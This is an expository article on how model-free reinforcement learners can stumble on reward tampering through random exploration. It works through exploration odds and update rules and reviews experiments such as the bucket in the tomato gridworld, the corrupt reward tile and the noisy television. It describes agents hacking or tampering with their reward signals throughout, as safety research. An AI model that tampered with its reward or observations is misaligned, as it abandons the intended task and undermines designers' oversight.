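# Reward tampering found by trial and error, without a model of the reward process

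## How a learner without a model can come to tamper with its reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning rule then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever preceded high reward. The reward may come from a sensor reading, a few lines of code, or a person who assigns scores. Reward tampering is behaviour that changes the process that produces the reward, or the inputs to that process, so that reward no longer tracks the task the designers intended. Much of the theoretical writing on the subject concerns an agent that works out how its reward is produced and plans accordingly. A far simpler agent could come to tamper by accident. If one of its actions happened to interfere with the reward process and raise the reward, the learning rule would make the agent more likely to repeat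 that action.

### States, actions and reward

A reinforcement-learning problem runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, such as a square on a grid. It takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability with which it takes each action in each state. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

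$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic.

An agent gets direct evidence only about the actions it takes, so it needs to explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently values most. Under a simple rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time, because half of its random choices are that action.

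### Two update rules

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it adjusts that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of this gap the update closes. Q-learning is off-policy because the rule uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes, even when it is an exploratory mistake. It therefore learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, which makes it on-policy.

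Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself, through its parameters $\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network). The classic version, REINFORCE, waits until an episode of $T$ steps is over and then applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\,\big(G_k - b(s_k)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The gradient at the end is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a_k$ more likely in state $s_k$. The baseline $b(s_k)$ is typically an estimate of the usual return from that state. An action becomes more likely if the return that followed it was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

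The Q-learning rule uses the reward as $r$, and the policy-gradient rule includes it in $G_k$. Neither rule has a term for where the reward came from. In Murphy's pseudocode, a single call to the environment gives the learner only the next state and the reward. Given the same states and actions, a reward for finished work and an equal reward from a jammed sensor produce the same update.

For example, suppose that honest work in some state ends the episode with a reward of 1, and that the agent has learned this value accurately. Another action, which the agent has never tried there, triggers a fault and ends the episode with a reward of 10. Its estimated value starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, one accidental trial raises the estimate to 2, so triggering the fault is the agent's highest-valued action from the next visit onwards. With a learning rate of 0.05, one trial raises the estimate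 only to 0.5, and the estimate passes that of honest work only after the third trial, when it reaches about 1.43. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the action's probability more directly. Because a return of 10 is far above a baseline near 1, the update after the first trial makes the action more likely.

Value also travels backwards along a path, which matters when tampering takes several moves. Murphy traces Q-learning on a line of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 1. In the first episode, only the last move gains value. The preceding move's value rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and the first move's value rises to 0.81 in the third.

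Q-learning with a table of values and a suitably shrinking learning rate is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. These values are optimal for the reward the agent receives. If tampering brings in more reward, and the state includes whatever the tampering changed, the guarantee covers learning to tamper too. It gives no useful estimate of how long that will take.

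### Models of the environment, of the reward process and of the self

"Without a model" needs some care, because an agent might represent its environment, its reward process or itself, and writers easily run these together.

In the standard sense, a model is a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines it as knowledge of two functions: $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $R(s,a)$, the reward. A model-based method learns these functions and derives its behaviour from them, while a model-free method learns its behaviour directly. Usage has barely changed in thirty years. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as estimation followed by planning and gives Q-learning as a leading model-free example. It also classes an algorithm as model-free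 if it needs substantially less storage than the full model would take.

A model of the reward process describes how the reward is produced. The function $R(s,a)$ can specify that standing on a certain tile brings a reward of 10 without explaining why. A model of the process would also show that the reward comes from a camera, that a program counts the objects in the picture, and that a photograph in front of the lens would change the count. An agent with such a model can predict the effect of an interference it has never tried. A model-based agent may well lack this knowledge, and would then have to come across tampering much as a model-free agent does.

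A self-model is an agent's representation of itself as part of the world, including its own learning and reward machinery. Standard theory has no self-models because it usually assumes that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "dualistic". A real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the environment, so an action can change the agent's own code whether or not the agent represents that fact. Conversely, an agent could understand the camera and the counting program fully without representing its own learning rule.

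The phrase "reward model" adds to the confusion. In Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, it means a reward function that is learned from a user's feedback and then supplies the agent's reward. This model is part of the reward process, and the agent doesn't need to represent it.

### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward process" for everything that provides the agent with reward. This is typically a reward function in code and a mechanism that collects sensory data for it, and sometimes also a way for a user to update the function. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended or true reward, which would encourage the agent to do the task the designers had in mind. An agent that tampers with the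 reward process weakens or breaks the link between the observed reward and that task.

Their running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In one version the observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

where each $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and flips when the agent stands on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both numbers to $+1$ and then collects everything. This is tampering with the reward function itself.

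Input tampering changes the inputs to the reward function but not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. Once the car has found the bug, it stops driving. Ordinary actions also change sensor readings (a robot that turns its head sees something different), so an agent tampers with the input only if it pushes the relationship between the observations and the facts that matter for the task beyond its intended range.

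In reward gaming, the reward process works as its designers built it, but they built it to reward the wrong thing. The 2017 gridworlds include a small boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as sailing round the track. The agent does this without interfering with how points are awarded.

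Leike and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction between gaming and tampering, and list places where an agent might interfere: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model reads, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward signal. They also note that the two problems may need different remedies. A more accurate reward function would in principle prevent gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the function, so preventing it may require more secure software and hardware around the function.

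Researchers disagree about where reward gaming ends and reward tampering begins, and some well-known experiments are borderline. In one of the 2017 gridworlds, a bucket makes dry tomato plants look watered once it is over the agent's head. Leike and colleagues (2017) classified this as reward gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the same suite for language models and labelled the tomato world observation or reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues write that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later in the same paper they describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". Much of this disagreement is about names. The bucket changes the input to the reward function but not the function itself, which fits the definition of input tampering well enough.

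Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard formal description of a problem, with its states, actions, transitions and rewards, is not enough to determine whether an act is reward-function tampering. Someone has to specify which tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds grid are the reward function. A model-free learner is not given this information, so it updates the value of a tampering tile the same way it updates the value of any other tile.

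### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the best-known account of an agent that alters its own observations, although Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about reward channels (Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020). The paper places an imaginary "delusion box" between the world and the agent. The box applies a function $d$ to each observation from the world, and the agent sees the result. The agent writes $d$ as part of its action; at the start, $d$ changes nothing. A reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and leaving it alone is worth less than $1 - P(1-\bar r)$. The agent therefore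 turns to the box no later than when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is one half. Agents that pursue a fixed goal or try to predict their inputs also use the box. Of the four kinds of agent compared, only one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of it.

All four agents plan ahead. Their design follows AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected outcome. Ring and Orseau did not examine how an agent discovers the box. They assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and believes in the box as strongly as their argument requires.

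### Foresight and accident

An agent with a model of its reward process can work out that a photograph over the lens would raise the count before it has ever held one up. A model-free learner can't work this out in advance, so its estimate for the tampering action stays where it started, or at whatever a neural network extrapolates from other experience, until the agent tampers once by accident. After that, the update rules can adjust the estimate without the agent understanding why tampering affects the reward.

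Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent can tamper with its reward and whether tampering would raise the reward it observes, but they leave open what sort of agent could exploit the opportunity. It might need advanced causal reasoning, or it might not, since "competence often precedes comprehension", a remark they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their real examples of tampering include the rats that Olds and Milner studied in 1954. The rats had an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and they pressed the button that worked it until they forgot to eat and sleep. They need not have understood the electrode to do this, though the experimenters had supplied the button.

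How well exploration can replace a model depends on how easily the agent tampers by accident when nobody has supplied a button for tampering, and on whether it can learn from the accident. The tampering action may be rare, especially if it takes several particular moves in the right order. Reward may be sparse, meaning zero on nearly every step, so the agent learns nothing from most of its experience. A step towards tampering can also take the agent away from work that already earns reward.

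## How long chance takes to find a tampering action

Suppose a learner has four actions at every step and has settled on a route that completes its task, for a return of 4. A specific sequence of $n$ actions near the start of that route interferes with the reward process and brings a return of 10. The learner uses epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so it takes each action other than the greedy one (the action with the highest estimated value) with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$. If every action in the sequence is non-greedy and the learner can start the sequence only once per episode, it completes the sequence with probability $p = 0.025^n$ in each episode. The probability that it does so at least once in $N$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^N$.

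| Steps in the sequence | Average wait for a find | Chance of a find in 100,000 episodes | Chance of a find in 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 episodes | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1,600 episodes | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 64,000 episodes | 79% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 2.56 million episodes | 3.8% | 98% |
| 5 | 102 million episodes | 0.1% | 9.3% |

A designer who tested this learner for 100,000 episodes would probably see the three-step sequence and almost certainly miss the five-step one. The number of episodes before the first find also varies widely by chance. The learner has a 50% chance of finding the three-step sequence within about 44,000 episodes, but it needs about 192,000 for a 95% chance.

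These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling $\epsilon$ makes the learner 8 times as likely to find a three-step sequence and 32 times as likely to find a five-step one. If the learner could start the sequence from 50 places along its route, the average wait to find a three-step sequence would fall from 64,000 episodes to roughly 1,300.

Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016), in *Success Probability of Exploration*, argue for judging an exploration rule by the probability that it achieves a desired result within a given number of steps. They count a run as a success only if the learner ends up with an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which is a stricter requirement than finding a tampering action once.

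### From a first find to a habit

Assume for now that the learner treats the whole tampering sequence as a single action with its own value. That value starts at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1, each time the learner finds the sequence, the value moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. After $k$ finds it is $10(1-0.9^k)$, so the first five values are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10. It first exceeds the task's value of 4 on the fifth find, which for $n=3$ takes about 320,000 episodes on average. Until then the learner keeps to its task, and an observer would see only a few acts of tampering, many thousands of episodes apart. With a learning rate above 0.4, one find would be enough.

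Q-learning normally updates the value of one action at a time, so value has to pass back step by step from the last action in a sequence to the first. Suppose the learner can return to its task from any halfway point without loss. If its estimates changed only when it completed the whole sequence, the value of the first action in a three-step sequence would not pass 4 until the 20th completion, which would take 1.28 million episodes at the original rate.

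Near misses remove most of this delay. The learner reaches the last halfway point about once in 1,600 episodes, and each visit updates the values of the actions that led there. By the fifth find, those values have risen almost to 4, because the learner can still do its task from there. The fifth find makes tampering the highest-valued action at the last halfway point. The next arrival there raises the value of the second action above 4, and the next arrival at the first halfway point does the same for the first action. In this example, step-by-step credit adds only about 1,640 episodes to the 320,000. The delay would be longer if the halfway points looked different each time, because the learner could not carry over what it learned from near misses.

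Replay shortens the wait by letting a learner store its experience and learn from each step more than once. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari video games, kept its last million steps in memory and replayed each one eight times on average. In the example, eight updates from a single find would raise the value of the last action from 0 to 5.7. One find could then be enough where five were needed before, and the wait for $n=3$ would fall from about 320,000 episodes to not much more than 64,000. But the Deep Q-Network also limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1. If tampering gave a reward of 10 in a single step and the task gave 4 in a single step, the learner would have received 1 for either.

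The order of replay can matter even more than the amount. Schaul and colleagues built a test called the Blind Cliffwalk, in which a learner must choose the right one of two actions in each of $n$ states, and any wrong choice ends the episode. They filled the memory by running every possible sequence once, so it held exactly one success. With 16 states, that is one sequence in 65,536. A learner that replayed steps at random needed exponentially more updates than one that always replayed the most useful step, as judged with hindsight. Prioritised replay, a practical rule that favours steps where the outcome differs most from the learner's estimate, also greatly reduced the number of updates. An unexpectedly high reward from tampering creates such a difference, so prioritised replay would probably select that step quickly. No form of replay helps before the learner first tampers, because the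 memory doesn't yet contain a tampering step.

### The price of getting there

Even a learner with perfectly accurate values will tamper only if tampering is worth the trouble. If the payoff comes after $n$ steps, the condition is

$$\gamma^n V_{\text{tamper}} - C > V_{\text{task}}$$

where $C$ is the discounted cost of getting there, and both the cost and the value of the task are measured from the start of the detour. With values of 10 and 4, no cost and $\gamma = 0.9$, tampering pays if it takes at most eight steps. A cost of 2 reduces the limit to four steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no cost, the limit is 91 steps. A fully myopic learner can learn to tamper only where a single action pays at once.

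Designers can use either term. They can place the objects that hold the reward too far away for a detour to be worthwhile, or they can penalize the act itself. In one maze experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a penalty of 0.1 for each press of a button that resets the agent's needs restored task performance in every run. If the condition fails, further exploration only confirms that the task is the better choice.

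Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a similar trade-off in the video game Snake, where a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" to the ordinary seeds. A seed gives a reward of $r_c$ and lengthens the snake by one cell, while a drug gives $k$ times that reward and lengthens it by $u$ cells. The drug therefore gives a large immediate reward but makes the rest of the game harder. They call a learner addicted if it prefers the drug even though the drug leaves it in a worse position.

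On an $n \times n$ grid with a snake of starting length $L_0$, they derive a sufficient condition for addiction:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

They also require $k/u < 1$, so that the drug gives less reward than seeds per cell of growth. The first condition makes the immediate gain larger than any the snake could still get by eating seeds.

Behzadan and colleagues then trained Q-learning agents with epsilon-greedy exploration on an 8 × 8 grid, with a starting length of 4, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 points per seed. They ran the training 20 times in each of three set-ups. In the baseline, the drug had no effect. In the other two, it gave 1.5 times as many points as a seed and added 4 cells to the agent's length, or gave 6 times as many points and added 8 cells. Agents in the baseline scored clearly higher than the others. Agents with an active drug ate only slightly more drugs than seeds,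 and the researchers suggest that these agents may have settled on a mediocre policy because they explored too little.

This is fairly weak evidence of addiction. The paper describes $k=6$ as satisfying both conditions, but on this grid the left side of the first is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. To meet it, $k$ would have to exceed 55, and the second condition would then require a drug that lengthens the snake by more than 55 cells on a board with 60 free cells. Addiction could still occur, since the first condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the experiments did not test the theory where it applies. The drug is also an ordinary part of the reward function, so eating it does not interfere with the reward process. The experiment is relevant to tampering mainly because the drug was always on the board, where the agents could easily find it by chance. Even so, they developed only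 a slight preference for it.

### Early bad luck

A learner can also give up on tampering because its first attempt went badly. Suppose the first attempt in the four-action example sets off an alarm and returns −20, which lowers the estimated value of tampering from 0 to −2. If every later attempt returns 10, the learner then needs seven of them, instead of five, to raise the estimate above 4. Epsilon-greedy exploration will eventually produce these attempts, because it explores all actions other than the current favourite equally often, however low their estimates. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, or that has stopped exploring by then, would never try tampering again.

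Softmax, another common exploration rule, takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choices more even. With $\tau = 1$ and the highest-valued action at 4, a single action valued at −2 is taken about one seventh as often as it would be at 0, so the penalty leaves fewer chances to correct the estimate.

Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it can occur even when learners don't avoid an option completely. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's true average is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end below zero. The bias arises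 because ten more samples dilute good early luck, but a single one leaves bad early luck with most of its weight. Denrell proves a similar result for learners that update with a fixed learning rate, as in the Q-learning example. Many learners will therefore undervalue tampering that works only some of the time.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested how exploration affects an agent whose reward is sometimes wrong. An outside attacker corrupted the reward, so the agent itself did no tampering. They trained a Sarsa agent on 50 random 20 × 20 grids, with goals worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1 placed 20 to 25 steps away. In the main experiments, the agent first had 1,000 episodes to find a route. After that, whenever it reached a goal, the attacker flipped the sign of the reward with a fixed probability.

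At an attack probability of 0.3, learners performed much worse within a few episodes under every exploration setting. Epsilon-greedy learners with low exploration rates then partly recovered, because they still reached a goal often enough to collect more positive rewards than negative ones. Softmax learners and learners with no exploration did not recover. At attack probabilities above 0.4, every learned policy failed.

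Policies failed at attack probabilities below 0.5, even though the average reward at the goal was still positive. The hot stove effect probably explains this. At an attack probability of 0.3, the learned value of a final step into a goal worth 1 should hover around 0.4. With the learning rate of 0.125 that Majadas and colleagues used, three flipped rewards in a row push that value below zero. At an attack probability of 0.4, the value hovers around 0.2, and two in a row are enough. The learner then begins to avoid the goal, so it gets less evidence that would correct the mistake. Majadas and colleagues also found that consecutive attacks did the most damage.

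Low exploration therefore gives some protection against misreported reward and makes chance tampering rarer. But a learner that had already picked up a tampering habit would be more likely to keep it if it rarely tried anything else, a drawback that the experiment could not show.

### When the task reward is sparse

The long waits so far assume a learner that already prefers another action. If the task reward is sparse and the learner has not found it yet, its value estimates may all still be zero. If it breaks ties at random, it takes each of the four actions with probability 0.25, and a three-step tampering sequence comes up on average once in 64 attempts instead of once in 64,000. For five steps, the average wait falls from 102 million attempts to 1,024. Because the learner has not yet found the task reward, its first successful tampering also gives tampering the highest value estimate.

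Sparse reward has the opposite effect if tampering is far away or takes many steps, because the learner gets no signal that it is getting closer. The learner may also complete the task first, and once it settles on a route for doing so, chance tampering becomes a thousand times rarer for $n=3$.

An exploration schedule that protects a learner well against an outside attacker can make accidental tampering far more likely if it starts high, because the learner acts more randomly early in training. Majadas and colleagues also ran learners whose $\epsilon$ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes, and these almost completely withstood attack probabilities below 0.3. In the four-action example, a learner on the same schedule would find the three-step tampering sequence about 20 times on average, with four fifths of those finds in the first third of training. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1,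 the expected number over 5,000 episodes is 0.08.

Theorists study the same kind of wait with a "combination lock", a chain in which one particular action at each step leads onwards and any other loses the chance of reward. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) considers a lock that takes up the first half of an episode of $H$ steps, with $A$ actions to choose from. Q-learning that starts from zero needs on the order of $A^{H/2}$ episodes to open it, because no estimate changes until the learner has completed the whole first half correctly. With four actions and 20 correct steps, that is about a trillion episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that epsilon-greedy still has a useful performance guarantee when a single action is enough.

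The wait becomes much shorter if the learner explores systematically. One method starts every estimate at the highest possible return and adds a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. In the version that Jin and colleagues analyse, the bonus on the $t$-th try of an action in a given state is

$$b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3 \iota}{t}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic term. After 100 tries it has shrunk to a tenth of its first size. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and since untried actions look excellent, it works its way through them without random moves. Jin and colleagues prove that its total regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy, grows only with the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by powers of $H$, $A$ and the number of states. The exponential wait disappears, and the learner still has no model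 of the environment. It needs only its table of values and a count for each entry.

Like the convergence guarantee for plain Q-learning, this guarantee concerns observed reward. If tampering yields the most observed reward, the learner must come to tamper in nearly every episode for regret to grow this slowly. The proof assumes a finite set of states and fixed-length episodes that each start afresh, so it does not cover tampering whose effects outlast an episode.

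Bonuses also help a learner get past penalties on the way to a reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example called deep sea, an $N \times N$ grid in which a boat moves down one row at each step, to the left or to the right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either a treasure worth $1$ or a bomb worth $-1$, and the boat reaches it only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. A learner that maximises its expected reward from what it already knows never goes to look, because the chest is worth nothing on average and the moves towards it are penalised. Random exploration takes about $2^N$ episodes to reach the chest, which for $N=50$ is more than a quadrillion. A learner that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise finds out within $N$ episodes. *Space-sampled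 Value Decay* (2026) notes that in a version where the treasure is certain, the small penalty makes going left look best everywhere until the learner has found the treasure once. A tampering sequence with a small penalty on every step would look just as unattractive.

### A television with a remote control

Counting visits is hard in environments with so many states that a learner rarely sees exactly the same one twice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reported little success in scaling up existing count-based methods and used curiosity instead. Their agent has a network that predicts a compressed form of the next observation from the current observation and the action, and the prediction error serves as a reward. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, which drives the agent to new ones.

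This predictor gives the agent a model of its environment, but the agent does not plan with it. PPO, a policy-gradient method, trains the agent's behaviour on the resulting reward. The agent has no model of the reward process.

Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity reward, a type of exploration bonus, in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn left or right, or stand still. With only the sparse task reward, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, it never found the goal. When the curiosity reward was added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

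They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent cannot learn to predict the next channel, so each change keeps producing prediction error. Changing the channel takes only one action, which an agent choosing at random among its five actions would take about every fifth step. The television slowed learning drastically, but given enough time, some agents still came to reach the goal consistently.

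The bonus was supposed to track progress in exploring the maze, but changing the channel altered the bonus's input without any such progress. This is close to input tampering, although one could also call it reward gaming, since the formula for the bonus worked as written. Either way, the agent found and repeated the trick without having to foresee it. An exploration bonus can bring a learner to a distant tampering action sooner, but the experiment shows that the bonus may itself be the easiest reward to exploit.

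Burda and colleagues had to build the television because they saw no such effect in the video games they tested. They did run into a fault in Pong, where agents driven only by curiosity controlled both players. The agents learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game emulator reached an internal limit, cycled through random background colours and stopped responding to their actions. The fault then broke their policy, so they found a flaw without learning to use it.

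Curious agents still have trouble with noise, whether or not they control it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television already on from one that the agent accidentally turns on with a remote control, and treats both as failure cases for rewards based on novelty or prediction error. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested noise that the agent could not influence. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained by a method that aims for a specified goal, and it kept returning there even after finding the goal.

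## A bucket over the sensors and a tile that misreports reward: the gridworlds of 2017

In the tomato-watering world of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent has to walk to a bucket to interfere with its reward. Leike and colleagues gave it a small garden of tomato plants, which it waters by stepping on them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward depends on how many plants look watered in its observation. When it stands in the bucket's cell, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. It then gets the highest possible observed reward while the real plants dry out. The true reward is a separate score, which the agent never sees, that counts the plants that really are watered.

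### Why the bucket is easy to find

In the code that Leike and colleagues released, the garden has 28 open cells, 13 of them with plants, and the bucket cell lies in a recess at the top right. The agent starts six moves away from it, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Each plant that looks watered adds 0.02 to the reward per step, so an agent that stays out of the bucket can get at most 0.26 per step. In practice it gets less, because a full circuit of the plants takes 18 steps and some dry out in the meantime. The code sets the drying chance at 5%, not the 3% in the paper. At 5%, an agent that keeps walking the circuit has about eight plants watered at any time and gets about 0.17 per step. An agent in the bucket gets 0.56 per step, because the code then displays every open cell as a watered plant, even the bare floor.

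An agent that moves at random has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching the bucket in its first six moves, but an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can get there by any route. Over a long random walk, it would spend equal time in each of the 29 cells, so about 3.4% of its steps would be in the bucket. Walls surround the bucket cell on three sides, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so three of the four actions keep it in the bucket and an average visit lasts four steps. A random walker therefore arrives about once every 116 steps, not much longer than one episode.

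The bucket also pays as soon as the agent steps in, and a single visit usually brings several high rewards in a row.

### What A2C and Rainbow learned

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow on this world. A2C is an on-policy policy-gradient method, and Rainbow is an improved version of the Deep Q-Network that, in the form they used, learns off-policy. Each learner had a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 1 million steps, or 10,000 full-length episodes. The researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, so the published curves average 15 runs.

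Rainbow's exploration rate fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. It therefore moved almost entirely at random at first, and would have spent a few hundred of its first 10,000 steps on the bucket tile. A2C samples actions from its policy instead of using epsilon-greedy exploration, and an extra term in training rewards it for keeping the policy varied.

Both learners came to use the bucket, which made their observed return high, while their true return stayed well below what an agent could get by watering. Çağatan and Zhao later estimated that the maximum return in this world is about 55 observed and about 15 true. These estimates fit the released code, in which an agent that walks straight to the bucket and stays there collects about 54, and an agent that walks the circuit collects about 17.

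The researchers scaled A2C's rewards by dividing each one by the largest reward the environment can give in a single step. With the values in the released code, a step in the bucket then counts as 1 and a step in a fully watered garden as 0.46. Division preserves the difference between the two rewards, unlike the fixed limit on rewards in the original Deep Q-Network, so A2C could still learn that the bucket gave more.

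The result shows that model-free learners can discover input tampering by trial and error, but it is little evidence of how often they would. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst runs but do not say which score they used to choose them. If it was observed reward, the dropped runs would include any in which the learner never settled in the bucket. They also report that both algorithms needed a fair amount of tuning to maximise observed reward well. In the tomato world, settings that achieve this produce tampering.

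### A tile that misreports its reward

Several of the same researchers ran a simpler experiment that year, described in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). They studied worlds where observed and true reward agree in most states and differ in the "corrupt" ones. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

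Their test world is a 5 × 5 grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. On one, two or four goal tiles, the observed and true rewards are both 0.9. Every other tile gives a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and the world never resets. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for 1 million steps with a discount factor of 0.9. The Q-learning agent explored with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a second version used softmax exploration.

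They compared these two with a "quantilising" agent, which walks at random until it has visited every tile. It then picks at random one of the tiles whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, goes there and stays. The table gives the average observed reward per step, followed by the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
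| Q-learning, softmax | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, by 1, so the gap between their averages is the share of steps on which the agent collected the false reward. For epsilon-greedy Q-learning this share is 89 to 91%, and random moves account for most of the rest. Results varied very little across the 100 runs, so practically every run must have ended on the corrupt tile. The agent gave up nearly all of a true reward of 0.9 for an observed gain of 0.1.

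That outcome is less obvious than it looks, because an agent gives up reward when it leaves a goal tile. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on a goal tile for ever is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. Walking to a corrupt tile two steps away and staying there is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$, but if the tile is three steps away, this is worth only 8.29. An agent already on a goal tile would therefore gain by leaving only if the corrupt tile was at most two steps away. But if the corrupt tile is three steps away, one random step towards it makes it worthwhile to carry on. An agent on the corrupt tile, however, never gains by going back to a goal. In a world that runs for a million steps without a reset, even an agent that first settles on a goal is therefore likely to end up on the corrupt tile.

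Softmax exploration reduced the share of false reward to between 55 and 64%, mainly because the agent moved around more, but its true reward stayed very low. Everitt and colleagues use a small example to show why ordinary random exploration gives so little protection. If only one action leads to the good state and many lead to the corrupt one, an agent that acts more randomly reaches the corrupt state more often.

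The quantilising agents did much better when there were several goal tiles. Like other exploring agents, they find the corrupt tile, but they don't prefer it to other high-reward tiles. With four goal tiles, the agent should choose the corrupt tile one time in five and average a true reward of 0.72, and the measured values are all close to that.

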